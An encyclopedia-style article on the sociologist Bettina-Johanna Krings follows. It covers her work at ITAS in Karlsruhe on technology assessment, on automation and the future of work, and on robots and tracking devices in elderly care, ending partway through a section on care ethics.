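# Bettina-Johanna Krings, sociologist of work and technology

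## Education, posts at ITAS, teaching and editing, 1994 to 2026

Bettina-Johanna Krings is a German sociologist who studies how technology changes paid work and the care of old people. Since 1995 she has worked at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe, now part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). In March 2025 she published *Technology or practices of care first?* with her ITAS colleague Nora Weinberger. Its author note lists her fields as the impact of technology on work, human-machine interaction, the methodology of technology assessment, and critical theory, a tradition of social criticism going back to the Frankfurt School.

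Her two main subjects, the future of people's jobs and how far machines can help to look after an ageing population, also come up constantly in the public debate about artificial intelligence (AI). She took up both well before the present generation of AI systems. The ITAS page for the project *Work and technology* lists her as leader and 2009 as the starting year, and her research on technology in elderly care dates from 2012. In the 2025 article, Krings and Weinberger conclude from such projects that political, cultural and economic settings strongly influence how organisations introduce a new technology and how people judge it, and they give the AI debate as an example. If they are right, understanding the effects of an AI system requires knowing which employer or care home is introducing it and why, as well as what the system can do.

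### Technology assessment

Technology assessment (TA) is research on the likely effects of a technology on society, usually meant to inform public decisions. The US Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. *Assessing Technological Innovations* (2022) recounts that polluted air and water were making people uneasy about new technologies at the time. Congress wanted "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology, according to the founding act, which Grunwald, Krings and colleagues quote in *Back to the Roots* (2025). In Germany, the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) has advised the federal parliament since 1990.

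In *Technikfolgenabschätzung*, a handbook that Krings co-edited, Böschen, Grunwald and colleagues (2021) define technology assessment (TA) as scientific research into the consequences of technology, chiefly those that arise from how people use it in a given setting and for a given purpose. TA researchers aim to advise members of parliament and ministries first of all, but also the wider public and sometimes the engineers who are developing a product. The people who have a mandate to make the decisions still make them.

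A study usually follows a scheme that Herbert Paschen, later the first head of ITAS, set out in 1975. The researchers define the problem and the task, then gather a broad base of information. From this they identify, analyse and evaluate possible consequences. Finally, they derive options for action and, where the client needs them, recommendations. Grunwald and colleagues think this scheme still guides TA.

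TA researchers deal with questions that a society has to settle collectively, such as what a safety standard should be, how to protect citizens' data, or which research the state should pay for. Their work differs from that of market forecasters, who ask what people will buy and at what price, and of engineers who test whether a machine meets a safety standard. Two examples from ITAS, both in KIT's *Press Release 140/2015* (2015), are whether energy from algae is sustainable over the whole life of the plant that produces it, and what makes people want to take part in parliamentary work online.

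The TA researcher Gotthard Bechmann explained in 1994 why it is hard to tell whether such advice was any good. If politicians heed a warning and the damage does not occur, nobody can show that it would have occurred otherwise. If they ignore the warning and the damage occurs, the warning was useless.

### ITAS and KIT

ITAS grew out of the Department of Applied Systems Analysis (AFAS) at the Forschungszentrum Karlsruhe, a large state research centre that began as a nuclear one. In its chronology, ITAS gives 1977 as the founding year of AFAS and Paschen as its head. The department ran TAB from the start, and ITAS still runs it. AFAS became ITAS on 1 July 1995, so Krings arrived in the institute's first year. She entered the field in the same year that Congress closed OTA.

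On 1 October 2009 the Forschungszentrum merged with the University of Karlsruhe to form KIT, and ITAS became a KIT institute. It moved from the research centre's grounds to central Karlsruhe in 2012. In 2025, its anniversary year, ITAS reported having more than 150 researchers. Armin Grunwald has headed the institute since 1999, from 2015 together with Michael Decker, and has also directed TAB since 2002. He and Krings co-edited both of the books about TA described below.

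Böschen and colleagues discuss the conflicts of interest that seem almost unavoidable when technology assessors and developers belong to the same organisation. The developers have hopes for their innovation, while the assessors look for its weak points. It is also difficult to persuade outsiders that the results are independent. The editors name no institute in this passage, but the description fits their own, ITAS, which has always worked inside a larger body that develops technology.

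### Degrees and the study of individualisation

Krings studied political science, sociology and anthropology at Heidelberg and took her Magister, a degree roughly equal to a master's, in 1994. The date comes from Knowledge Society's *Bettina Johanna Krings*, an undated profile on a research website. EconBiz's *Bettina-Johanna Krings*, an author entry in a catalogue of economics literature, lists her as a researcher at ITAS from 1995. She received her doctorate from the University of Frankfurt in 2015 with a thesis on "Individualisation as a life strategy". Birgit Blättel-Mink and Tilla Siegel supervised it.

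Individualisation is a sociological thesis about modern societies that Ulrich Beck made prominent in Germany in the 1980s. Beck held that class, family and religion no longer determine in advance how a person will live. People leave inherited ties and lose the certainties that guided what earlier generations believed and did, while labour markets, schools and welfare offices constrain them in new ways. They now have to choose how to live and answer for the choice, within rules that other people have made. Sociologists have argued ever since about how much of this is true. Some doubt that social inequality shapes lives less than it did, and some object that institutional change does not by itself show that people live differently.

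Outside sociology, the word "individualisation" mostly has negative connotations of loneliness and selfishness. In *Strategien der Individualisierung* ("Strategies of individualisation"), Krings (2016) treats the demand to individualise as a necessary challenge in modern societies. She draws on the theory of Niklas Luhmann, who criticised the individualisation thesis in its usual form. In Luhmann's sociology, society consists of communications, and each of its specialised systems deals with a person in only one respect, such as a plaintiff in court or a customer in a shop. No system takes in the whole person, so people have to work out for themselves who they are. This account explains individualisation by the structure of modern society, without assuming moral decline.

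*Strategien der Individualisierung* (2016) is very probably Krings's published doctoral thesis. It appeared a year after the doctorate, on the same subject and under a similar title, and follows the usual structure of a German thesis, from the state of the debate through theory and research design to the results. However, neither the publisher's description nor the German National Library's record identifies it as a thesis.

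Krings tested the idea with narrative interviews, in which the researcher asks people to tell their life story at length and in their own order. She presents the results as four patterns:

- individualisation within family traditions, under the heading "I did not have much choice";
- individualisation as a search for oneself ("I had no plan at all");
- individualisation as active adaptation ("Life itself taught me");
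- individualisation as subjective freedom, where the heading makes the perception of one's own freedom a matter of consciousness.

From these cases she turns to what she calls the blind spots of the debate. One is the family. She finds that individuals are tied back into it, whereas in the simple form of the thesis they leave it. Another is the psychological idea of individuation, the process by which someone becomes a distinct person, which sociologists tend to keep separate from their own concept. She also looks at how people decide and act under pressure to individualise, and at therapy as a model for reflecting on one's own conduct. Finally, she proposes ways to widen the sociological concept.

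Krings designed the study as exploratory, which limits what it can prove. Life stories are good evidence of how people explain their choices to themselves, and a few are enough to show that a general thesis has left something out. They do not show how common each pattern is, or whether the storyteller remembers the choice accurately.

### Posts and teaching

Her later titles are harder to date. EconBiz and Knowledge Society both list her as head of the ITAS research area "Knowledge society and knowledge policy", but neither gives years. The Knowledge Society profile includes her 2015 doctorate, which suggests that she headed the area in 2015 or later, but her start date is unknown. Her author note from March 2025 lists her only as "senior researcher at ITAS and lecturer at KIT". She had probably given up the headship by then, though the two-line note may simply omit it. ITAS announced a book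 of hers in November 2025 without stating her post, so her exact position in 2026 is also unknown.

Besides lecturing, she helps run a degree programme. Her undated KIT staff page, *Bettina-Johanna Krings*, lists her under "Coordination" for Liberal Arts and Sciences, which has a bachelor's track and an international branch.

### The 2021 handbook

Krings edited *Technikfolgenabschätzung. Handbuch für Wissenschaft und Praxis* ("Technology assessment: a handbook for science and practice") with Stefan Böschen, Grunwald and Christine Rösch. Its roughly 500 pages cover the history of TA in fields such as energy and mobility, its institutions, theories and methods, and its future. According to ITAS's *New handbook on technology assessment* (2021), the editors produced the book because decisions about technology are becoming more complex and uncertain, which increases the need for advice. Krings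 wrote the introduction and conclusion jointly with the other three editors but contributed no chapter of her own.

In the introduction, Böschen and colleagues say they want to give guidance on how to produce TA knowledge, not merely collect what TA researchers know. They base this guidance on a contrast between two ways of thinking. In "technical optimisation", the assessor fixes the surroundings in a model and looks for the best option within it. A chapter on fuels takes roughly this approach, scoring several production routes under different sets of weights for cost, environment and society. "Thinking in alternatives" means reopening the question, for example by asking whether people could travel in a way that needs less fuel. The editors hold that each way of thinking corrects the other. A model has to leave things out to give an answer, so someone has to keep asking what it left out.

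The editors are frank about the weaknesses of their field. They cite Johannes Weyer's 1994 complaint that TA theorists say nobody can anticipate the future, while TA practitioners deliver reports to clients that do exactly that. Many researchers have avoided the difficulty by concentrating on process, such as bringing the right people together and running citizens' meetings, which raises the question of what else they are experts in. The editors' answer relies on Fritz Gloede's 1992 argument that TA researchers can never stand wholly outside the conflicts they study. Researchers should keep a "relative distance" from politics, the academic disciplines and the public, and remember that their findings have only relative validity. This position is honest, but it gives clients little guidance when two assessments disagree.

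The institutions are also fragile. The editors list closures, including OTA in 1995, an academy for TA in Baden-Württemberg, and the Danish and Flemish bodies in 2012 and 2013. They attribute these to the institutions' advisory role, because those who advise decision-makers may also annoy them. Ties with business have remained weak, partly because companies fear that assessors will only raise objections and partly because TA researchers publish what firms would rather keep private.

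In the introduction, the editors cite a 2018 work by Krings and write that technical surroundings and a society's understanding of itself are gradually merging, so technical solutions to social problems keep producing new problems. They think this is especially true of digital technology. Kamp reviewed the handbook in *Update und Kompendium* (2021), which appeared in TATuP, the TA journal that ITAS publishes.

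### "Back to the Roots"

For the second volume, Grunwald, Krings, Andreas Lösch and Dirk Scheer chose nineteen German texts on TA from 1975 to 1999 and had them translated into English. Most had appeared in anthologies that are now hard to find. Nomos published the book in September 2025, and in *Back to the Roots of Technology Assessment* (2025) ITAS presents it as timed for the institute's thirtieth anniversary. On the publisher's page for *Back to the Roots* (2025), the editors say they also want it to serve as another book for teaching and for training doctoral students.

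Krings is named first on the long introduction, in which she and her co-authors, including Grunwald, sort the texts under risk, advice, participation and theory. After most of the texts, they ask what has become of the argument since. They find that, in general, the discussion has shrunk. In the 1980s and 1990s, TA researchers disputed whether scientific advice to politicians could work at all and whether a democracy needed citizens to take part in it. Today they are more likely to discuss which format suits an online consultation. The editors do not want to set theory against practice, but they plainly regret the loss and insist that the old problems are unsolved.

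Their best example is participation. From 1991 to 1993 the Berlin Social Science Center brought industry, critics and scientists together to assess crops genetically engineered to resist herbicides. During the assessment, companies released such plants outdoors, and the environmental groups walked out. Gloede thought this happened because the parties had come for different things. Organisers can invite people into an assessment to improve the decision, to give them a democratic say, or to help all sides learn. These organisers had never settled which of these they were offering, and better meeting formats would not have solved that problem.

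The volume is limited as a history of TA because the editors looked for texts that had left visible traces in the field, so approaches that died out are unlikely to appear. Many of the chosen texts originated at ITAS, and two are by Grunwald, so the volume shows the tradition as the people who continued it see it.

The only remark about AI comes in the discussion of Renate Mayntz, a sociologist who wrote in 1986 against the belief that a state with enough data and good enough models could steer society. She argued that politicians follow their own logic and would not accept TA as a tool for this. Grunwald and colleagues think the belief is coming back "due to digitalization and the AI euphoria". They recommend rereading Mayntz because, they write, many computer scientists in particular now consider a predictable world achievable.

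## Research on automation, AI and the future of work, 2009 to 2026

Krings has led the ITAS project *Work and technology* since 2009. She works with Linda Nierling, Philipp Frey and António Moniz, an industrial sociologist who also teaches at NOVA University in Lisbon. They study how jobs change when employers introduce new machines or software. In texts from 2015 to 2024, Krings and her co-authors argue that these changes depend on the technology and also on how managers organise the work, the cost of labour and how much say the workers have.

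### Marx's "productive force"

The project starts from Karl Marx, who studied industrial work as machines were reshaping it and called technology a "productive force". According to ITAS's project description, he used the term to cover machines and processes as well as the state of technical knowledge, workers' skills, and how a workforce divides up and organises its labour.

Krings, Moniz and Nierling (2015) set out the theory more fully in *Bridging the gap of technology and work*, a talk at a Karlsruhe workshop. They argue that companies mechanise because of competition, the wish to produce faster, or the cost of labour relative to machinery, and not because technical development has a momentum of its own. The machines then change how people work, for example by breaking a job into smaller steps.

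According to ITAS, a causal model can hardly describe the relationship between innovation and work today. A simple causal model would assign each innovation a fixed effect, such as a certain number of lost jobs. Assigning such an effect is especially difficult for information technology. According to Krings and colleagues, companies use computer networks to divide a business into separate operations and spread them over several countries. If a software developer's job changes, the cause may be a new program, a decision to move part of the work abroad, or both, since the program may make the move possible.

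This is a good reason to distrust simple forecasts, but it yields few forecasts of its own. It does imply that the same technology should affect work differently under different employers and in different countries, which researchers can check. If jobs changed in the same way everywhere, the simple model would be right. The three speakers ended with open questions, including how politicians could regulate something so complex.

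### People and industrial robots

Moniz and Krings looked for such differences in factories. They interviewed robotics researchers, managers, safety experts, engineers and members of workers' committees during two KIT projects on industrial robots, which ran from 2012 to 2015, and a European project on virtual work. *Robots Working with Humans or Humans Working with Robots* (Moniz and Krings, 2016) combined the interviews with a literature review.

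At the time, industrial robots were still concentrated in a few industries. Factories worldwide averaged about 66 robots per 10,000 employees, while Japanese carmakers had more than 1,500. Manufacturers were also developing robots that could work beside people and had "intuitive" controls. A worker might program such a robot by guiding it through a movement by hand, without writing code.

Moniz and Krings conclude that a robot does not determine how a company organises the work around it. Experts told them that companies choose between several forms of organisation before installing a robot. In a few companies, well-trained operators adjust the programs, check quality, do basic maintenance and step in when something goes wrong. In others, the operators only watch the process and follow standard procedures, and their jobs may eventually become superfluous.

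The choice affects skilled and less skilled workers differently. Highly qualified people have better chances of getting the richer jobs, while the less skilled are likely to end up "pushing buttons". When a robot takes over simple, repetitive work, it usually displaces low-skilled workers, who then supervise the machine, move to another part of the factory or lose their jobs. When a robot relieves people of physical strain in a complex task, they tend to stay and need new skills, such as programming and managing data.

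In practice, companies have less freedom than this suggests, because an installed system can restrict how managers organise the work. Adjusting to it often causes conflict. Robot manufacturers usually design for a programmer or a computer expert and neglect the operator. They also sell technical solutions without organisational ones, so a company will very probably keep its old way of producing after the robots arrive. This can create safety problems. An operator who has to watch many complicated displays may concentrate on the simplest and miss a fault developing elsewhere.

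Moniz and Krings advise against making fully autonomous systems a primary goal. For complex tasks, they want robots to assist skilled workers rather than replace them. They recommend that companies consider job rotation, more varied tasks and work groups that make some of their own decisions. They also recommend that social scientists join the developers while a system is being designed.

The interviews are suitable evidence that companies have options, but weaker evidence about which option is more profitable. Moniz and Krings report "preliminary results" that link workers' participation to better performance, but they give no figures and do not say how many people they interviewed. This matters because they regard productivity as the main reason companies buy robots. If a factory where workers only push buttons is just as profitable, its managers have little reason to follow the advice.

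### From automatable tasks to lost jobs

In the best-known estimate of how many jobs machines could take over, Carl Benedikt Frey (not the Frey of the ITAS project) and Michael Osborne of Oxford University concluded in 2013 that 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk. *Technology as enabler of the automation of work*, which Krings, Moniz and Frey submitted in April 2020 and published in 2021, examines the meaning and limits of this estimate.

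Frey and Osborne first drew on the literature and a workshop with machine-learning researchers to identify abilities that machines still lacked: perception and dexterity, creativity, and social intelligence. They then used a US government database to work out how far the tasks in more than 700 occupations required these abilities. They classed an occupation as high-risk if its probability of automation exceeded 70 per cent. Budget analysts, for example, scored 94 per cent. Frey and Osborne described the jobs in this group as "potentially automatable", over perhaps a decade or two.

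In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that only 9 per cent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. They used survey data on the tasks people perform, whereas Frey and Osborne had rated whole occupations. Most occupations mix routine and non-routine tasks. A computer can do an accountant's bookkeeping, but the accountant may still have to deal with unusual cases, so the job as a whole is harder to automate. For Germany, two studies that adapted Frey and Osborne's method produced figures of 59 and 42 per cent.

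Krings and colleagues think the size of the number matters less than what it measures. All these studies estimate technical potential, meaning what machines could do. Many readers took the results as forecasts of unemployment. Several things have to happen before a task that a machine could do becomes a job that somebody loses:

- The machine has to cost less than the wages it saves.
- Unions, voters and lawmakers have to let the employer introduce it.
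- The employer has to cut the job instead of giving the worker other tasks.
- New jobs elsewhere have to be too few to make up for the loss.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whom the article cites, argue that a machine only slightly better than the workers it replaces may reduce employment more than a very good one. It displaces people but raises productivity so little that it creates hardly any new demand for labour. This is most likely where wages are low and workers are plentiful.

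Krings and her co-authors doubt that automation will turn out well for workers. In the past, people who lost factory jobs could often find work in services, but machines can now take over service jobs too. Many governments have also cut back the welfare state that would have to support those who lose out. In the article, they propose giving workers a say while engineers are still designing the technology. They also want training and decentralised decision-making, which they expect to reduce the number of jobs that machines replace. They argue that organisations in which workers take part can be more efficient than those with traditional management.

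The distinction between technical potential and job loss is sound, and it corrected a common mistake. The case for participation is weaker, because the article is a review without new data and supports the efficiency claim mainly with other people's research on automation. Its summary of the debate is also too simple. After reporting estimates from 9 to 59 per cent and warning that the studies are hard to compare, the article states that scientists agree on a great potential for automation, with almost one in two tasks replaceable within one or two decades. Estimates of half of all tasks and a tenth of all jobs can both be right, since few jobs consist almost entirely of automatable tasks, but the article does not explain this.

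Moniz, Krings and Frey addressed the theoretical side of the problem in *Technology and work* (2018), published in TATuP, asking in the subtitle whether the subject needed new sociological approaches. Krings and Moniz then wrote *Assessing technologies in industrial production* (2024), a chapter in a handbook edited by Grunwald, on how technology assessment (TA) researchers in various countries and periods have dealt with industry. They hypothesize that the growing number of TA studies over three decades reflects society's concern about jobs and qualifications. They credit TA with making people aware of both good and bad effects, offering decision-makers a range of options, and drawing attention to ethical values in industrial work. The number of studies is reasonable evidence of concern, though it also depends on what governments choose to fund and cannot show whether working conditions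 improved in any factory.

### New Work

The robot and automation studies deal with paid jobs and how to improve them. In November 2023, Krings went further and asked whether paid employment should remain the model for work. Her article, *New Work und die Zukunft der Arbeit* ("New Work and the future of work"), appeared in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, a magazine of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education.

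Krings begins with the philosopher Frithjof Bergmann, who founded the New Work movement. By her account, he developed the idea in the 1970s in Flint, an American car-making city where an entire industry closed and left many people unemployed. He wanted to help them find work they "really, really" wanted to do. The first New Work centre opened in Flint, and others followed around the world. In one project in Vancouver, homeless young people grew vegetables on the roofs of high-rise buildings.

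Bergmann thought the wage system itself was sick, and Krings sets out three of his reasons. The system divides society, since some people cannot live on one job while others fall ill from the pressure of theirs. Companies automate in the wrong places, mechanising some steps but leaving young people to put a slice of minced meat between two halves of a bun all day. And as large-scale business takes over farming in poorer countries, more people there depend on wages and have to migrate to find paid work.

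Bergmann's alternative was economic as well as personal. He proposed networks of small regional workshops, each making 30 to 50 different products, such as furniture. He welcomed advanced technology because he expected digital networks to make hierarchies unnecessary. He thought people would come to see work as something that strengthens them, and no longer only as a means of survival. He expected the economic system to evolve and did not want to abolish it.

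Companies now use the term New Work much more narrowly, for coaching, self-assessments, digital tools, flexible hours and open offices with places to play or withdraw. They hope to motivate and retain their staff and make them more efficient. Many younger employees also want such conditions, and labour shortages put employers under pressure to provide them. Krings still sees some of Bergmann's original idea in start-ups where teams slowly learn to share decisions and reflect on their own conduct.

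She complains that companies carry out only a small part of Bergmann's idea. They start with the individual employee and leave social conditions unchanged. Bergmann began with people who had no job and hardly any prospects, such as prisoners or young people with drug problems, and a pleasant office does not help them.

Krings's main conclusion is that society has to rethink paid employment from the ground up if people are to do what they really want. In a wage system, work largely means what an employer will pay for, and people depend on it for their income, social insurance and place in society. Krings draws on older debates about an economy without growth, whose participants also count care, housework and artistic activity as work. They ask how people could have a secure livelihood and take part in society without depending on a wage. Krings also supports what the philosopher Lisa Herzog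 calls "democratic control" of the economy and the world of work, because she thinks the pandemic and the war in Ukraine have shown that markets alone cannot solve social problems.

Krings includes the main objections herself, finding that Bergmann often idealises work and hardly does justice to the variety of real jobs. She takes from Herzog the points that people should not make paid work too central to their lives and that societies could use gains in efficiency to work less and spare natural resources. Collective bargaining, social insurance and workers' rights to a say in their companies have also made employees' lives much better over the past century. Anyone who wants to replace the wage system has to explain how people would keep these protections, most of which depend on having an employer.

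Krings largely accepts these points. She defends New Work on the grounds that Bergmann went beyond criticism, trying his idea out in projects and wanting people's experience to be the test. That is a fair defence of the experiments, but it does not answer the objection. The examples come mostly from Bergmann's own books, and Krings does not report how many participants found lasting work. Nor does she explain who would do the necessary jobs that few people really want, or how a society would pay for livelihoods without wages. She calls New Work a "normative" framework, a standard for judging how people work now, and it is more useful for that than as a plan.

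### AI at work

In these texts, Krings treats AI as one digital technology among several. In October 2016, Moniz and Krings listed it with robots, sensor networks and big data as new technical options for industry in *Special Issue on Robots and the Work Environment*. In an article submitted in 2020, Krings, Moniz and Frey observed that most new production models aimed at higher productivity now relied on AI and machine learning, and that questions of responsibility, risk and the quality of working life remained unresolved.

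Her work on AI has since become more practical. Alpers and Krings (2023) gave a public talk for KARL, a centre in the Karlsruhe region for AI in work and learning. The talk, *KI-Gestaltung und ELSA*, covered the ethical, legal and social aspects of designing AI systems. Members of the ITAS project also gave seven talks with AI in the title between November 2021 and January 2025.

She states her position most clearly in the New Work essay of November 2023, which calls for more debate about the ethics of digital technology, especially in health care, because people are now deciding what it will be for. She describes a choice between a system that measures success by economic efficiency and judges workers by how willingly they adapt, and one that puts the quality of the work first. She presents this choice as still open, as she and Moniz had done for robots.

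The essay and the 2021 article are somewhat at odds. Krings and her co-authors argued in 2021 that participation makes companies more efficient, which would give employers their own reasons to improve the quality of work. If that is wrong, ethical debate alone is unlikely to persuade employers, and laws or union pressure would be needed. Her support for democratic control of the economy suggests that she does not expect employers to improve work voluntarily.

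Krings's most testable statement relevant to AI is still her 2021 claim that the ability to automate a task does not by itself destroy a job. Frey and Osborne's estimate covers the period to about 2033, so it cannot be fully tested yet. The evidence on robots so far favours Krings. *Automation, AI and the future of work*, an undated report from Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, finds that robots are "reshaping job roles, not eliminating them" for now. They take over repetitive tasks, while workers move towards oversight, problem-solving and technical support. The effects on job quality are mixed, as Moniz and Krings had expected.

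However, Eurofound also finds that robots remain concentrated in large companies and in manufacturing. This is weak evidence about office work, where a company can introduce an AI system without rebuilding a production line. The low estimate of 9 per cent depended on the non-routine parts of a job being hard to automate. By 2026 AI systems can write software and analyse documents, so that figure is no longer a reliable guide to how many jobs are exposed. Costs, laws and demand can still keep jobs from being lost when a machine is able to do the work, but the case for expecting few losses now depends more on them.

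## Research on robots and other technology in elderly care, 2012 to 2026

Krings's research on care technology began with a request from the German research ministry, which was paying ITAS and a consultancy to find new topics for innovation research. A panel of outside experts rated "living with robots in private households" as very urgent. The experts also complained that technology assessment researchers had approached robots almost entirely through "technology push", starting from a machine and asking what it might do. The ministry asked for a short study to check this complaint and, if it was right, to propose research that started from what people in care need.

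### The 2012 study of service robots

In *ITA-Monitoring "Serviceroboter in Pflegearrangements"* (2012), Krings, Böhle and colleagues concluded that the experts were largely right. Michael Decker led the project, and Linda Nierling and Christoph Schneider were the other authors. The team reviewed published research and did no fieldwork. The study came out as a preprint in December 2012 and as a book chapter in 2014.

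Service robots help people instead of making goods. They range from lawnmowers and robotic wheelchairs to RIBA, a Japanese machine for lifting and carrying patients. The study also covers flats with built-in sensors and motors, which have the same components as a robot, and "artificial companions", which adapt to one user and may simulate feelings. The settings are home care, old people's homes and hospitals. In each, Krings and colleagues want researchers to examine the whole "care arrangement", meaning who looks after the person, where, how much, and how relatives and paid staff share the work. A remote monitoring system, for example, can change the arrangement even when it works as intended, by splitting care into separate tasks and giving them to different people.

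Krings and her co-authors question the usual argument for care robots, which is that there will be more old people and too few carers, so machines will have to help. They accept that demand for care will grow. In 2007, 2.25 million people in Germany needed care, and projections available in 2012 put the figure for 2050 at between 3.3 and 4.4 million, depending on how healthy old people would be. But they object that the argument is based on changes in the age structure alone, with everything else assumed to stay the same. Relatives provided about two thirds of all care, so working hours and forms of housing also affect how much professional help a country needs.

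Developers also promise that robots will keep old people independent. The authors ask who would really gain independence. A robot that watches over a parent may mainly relieve the children, who may then visit less. The authors call the wish for relief entirely legitimate, and they note that supporters of the technology expect social contact to increase. The authors doubt that anyone can predict the outcome. They are also wary of the promise to relieve staff, because care homes are under severe pressure to cut costs. In many cases, they write, carers burn out because of how the work is organised, which a robot would not change.

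Their main example of technology push is a 2011 study by Sibylle Meyer for the ministry and VDE, an engineering association. The old people in the study readily accepted machines that vacuum floors, were less keen on health monitoring, and had little enthusiasm for robots that provide care or conversation. They clearly rejected robots that replace human workers. Krings and her co-authors value these results but criticise the study's aim of finding out how to raise acceptance, because it assumes from the start that technology is the answer.

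One result in Meyer's study complicates their own position, since evidently not everyone wants human contact in every part of care. Old people in Japan reportedly accept automated washing facilities fairly readily because no carer has to see or touch them, and Meyer's interviews largely supported this.

The authors proposed five follow-up projects, on the needs and fears of people in care, the future of care work, public debate, scenarios for good care, and artificial companions. The last is the most critical of the technology. A talking robot that fetches things is plainly a tool, as is a screen for calling relatives, but some companions are meant to offer affection and understanding, and their designers do not want users to see them as mere technology. People with the weakest judgement are the easiest to deceive in this way. The authors thought an assessment might show that this kind of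 companion is unacceptable in care and should get no public money. Whether such companions are acceptable is a more pressing question now than in 2012, because AI systems can hold long, fluent conversations.

The literature review supports the complaint about what researchers have been asking, but it cannot show that starting from people's needs produces better devices. It also includes WiMi-Care, a project in which robots did fairly well. Researchers involved staff and residents and tried out two robots in a care home for fourteen days. A driverless transport vehicle noticeably relieved the staff, and residents with mild dementia accepted water from a second robot without fear. The project's researchers warned that such a short trial had not led residents to think seriously about living with robots.

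### The Bundestag's work on care robots

TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office, ran a project on care robots from 2016 to 2018 under Christoph Kehl. The project summary, *Robotics and assistive neurotechnologies in the care sector*, reports that few products had reached everyday care despite long and intensive development. TAB cites "various experts" who attribute this to developers paying too little attention to people's needs. It recommends that developers start from the help people really need and not from technical feasibility alone.

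Kehl (2018), in *Wege zu verantwortungsvoller Forschung und Entwicklung im Bereich der Pflegerobotik*, cites the 2012 study as a source for this criticism. He supports the criticism by comparing Paro, a robot seal for people with dementia, with robot vacuum cleaners. The two are about equally complex, but only the vacuum cleaners sell in the millions, so Kehl concludes that care robots lack a clear benefit for their users.

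ITAS runs TAB, so TAB's agreement with Krings is not fully independent. But the federal government's 2016 report on old age reached a similar conclusion, that developers had not yet produced assistance systems that customers and the bodies that pay for care sufficiently accepted.

On 20 February 2019, experts discussed TAB's topic with members of the Bundestag. The abstracts, which Graf, Hülsken-Giesler and colleagues (2019) published in *Robotik in der Pflege*, include a comment by Krings in the form of three theses:

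- Research since 2012 had made people more aware of the problems of mechanising care. Funding programmes that put "the human being at the centre" had led to many projects that did justice to the complexity of the subject. There was broad agreement that autonomous systems should only assist.
- Researchers still had little systematic knowledge of how technology changes care. Krings suggested studying care before and after a technology arrives. Her examples were mostly ordinary software, such as programs for care records and for managing kitchens.
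- Technology also changes what people regard as good care. It encourages them to value efficiency, to record what they can count, and to treat care as a commodity. Because carers, patients and managers judge good care differently, Krings called for a public debate about it.

The second thesis is the most useful for research because it is a call for evidence that the field lacked. The first is surprisingly generous given her 2012 criticism and what she wrote in 2025.

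Another speaker was the nursing scientist Manfred Hülsken-Giesler, who had co-written with Krings the introduction to a 2015 issue of TATuP on technology and care. Although he was a critic of technology push, he rejected the common view that robots should handle only logistics and paperwork, because he thought this would waste their potential. He wanted them to support the core of nursing, with the consent of the people receiving help.

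### MOVEMENZ: needs before devices

Krings, Decker and Nora Weinberger worked on MOVEMENZ, a project funded by the research ministry in 2014 and 2015. It looked at how people with dementia could stay mobile and make their own decisions. *Technische Unterstützung für Menschen mit Demenz?* (Weinberger and Decker 2015) describes the method and interim results.

TA researchers often work alongside engineers as they develop a device, and involve its future users in the process. This approach, known as constructive TA, begins with an idea for a device. In MOVEMENZ, however, the researchers left open what engineers would build, and even who would use it, until they had studied the need.

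Four or five team members spent two weeks in a care home, quietly observing from morning to evening. They grouped their notes by theme and derived hypotheses about where people needed help. They then interviewed the director, the head of nursing and six residents with dementia individually, and held separate group discussions with professional carers, volunteers and relatives. The interviewers asked about help in general first and about technology only later. Engineers proposed devices to meet the needs, the people in the home commented, and the engineers revised their proposals.

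The residents were between 84 and 96 years old, and most had advanced dementia. The managers thought only six could take part in an interview, and even they could not name specific needs. Two could not imagine technical help, and one did not want any. The other three reacted cautiously but positively to suggestions such as a device to help them find their way back from a walk.

A trainee on the staff reported that residents were afraid of a mobile lifting device and that carers had to explain it to them repeatedly. Another carer suggested that technology could help indirectly, by taking over other work and leaving more time for residents. Weinberger and Decker conclude that a person with dementia can benefit from a device that somebody else uses. They also found many needs that no device could meet, such as more staff, and passed these on to a round table of experts who were to develop options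 for politicians.

This is the strongest evidence in the section for studying care before building a device, because a team that started with a device would probably have missed both points. However, it comes from one home. It also includes little from the residents themselves, so the method relied on relatives and carers to speak for them, and their interests can differ from the residents'. A daughter may care most about safety, while her father wants to go for a walk without anyone watching him.

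Krings's role in the project is clear only in outline. Weinberger and Decker thank her for her contributions and take the idea of the care arrangement partly from the 2012 study. She, Weinberger, Decker and Johannes Hirsch also edited the 2018 volume on the project's methods and results.

### The QuartrBack tracker

Weinberger and Decker planned for MOVEMENZ to lead directly into a project to develop a device. That project was very probably QuartrBack, which ran from 2015 to 2018 and produced a location tracker. In their 2025 article, Krings and Weinberger count QuartrBack among "our scientific projects" but do not describe its design or say how many people participated or who did what.

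The tracker illustrates what it means to assess a need first. Many people with dementia have a strong urge to walk about, but they may get lost or fail to recognise a motorway as dangerous. They need to go out and come back safely. A tracker is one way to meet that need, but a volunteer could also go with them, or the home could provide a safe route.

If a tracker still seems sensible, the next question is what each person would have to do. Weinberger and Decker give the example of relatives who have to look at a tablet to find out where the person with dementia is. They may dislike this but put up with it for its benefit. The person with dementia has to carry the device and perhaps operate it.

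The QuartrBack team wanted the tracker to preserve users' freedom of movement and independence. But according to Krings and Weinberger, users often found it overwhelming, and nearly all those with dementia eventually forgot how to use it or that they had it.

Krings and Weinberger present this as a failure to consider the user. If QuartrBack did follow from MOVEMENZ, the case also counts against their own method of assessing needs first. The researchers already knew that people with advanced dementia can hardly operate a device themselves, yet the result still depended on the wearer's memory. A tracker sewn into a coat, which only a carer has to operate, would fit the MOVEMENZ findings better, although it would be harder to know whether the wearer agrees to being tracked.

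### Care-sensitive technology assessment

In the 2025 article *Technology or practices of care first?*, Krings and Weinberger turn these experiences into a general argument based on the ethics of care, a feminist approach that starts from people's dependence on one another and from the practice of caring. Berenice Fisher and Joan Tronto defined caring in 1990 as everything people do to "maintain, continue, and repair" their world. That world includes bodies, relationships and the environment, so a building or a machine can be part of care.

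The approach also has an economic side. Feminist writers have argued since the 1970s that paid work depends on cooking, cleaning and looking after others, most of which women do without pay. Krings and Weinberger think Germany still undervalues such work, and that privatisation and competition have shifted attention from patients' needs to financial goals since the 1990s. The article is related to Krings's essay on New Work, which drew on proposals to count care as work.

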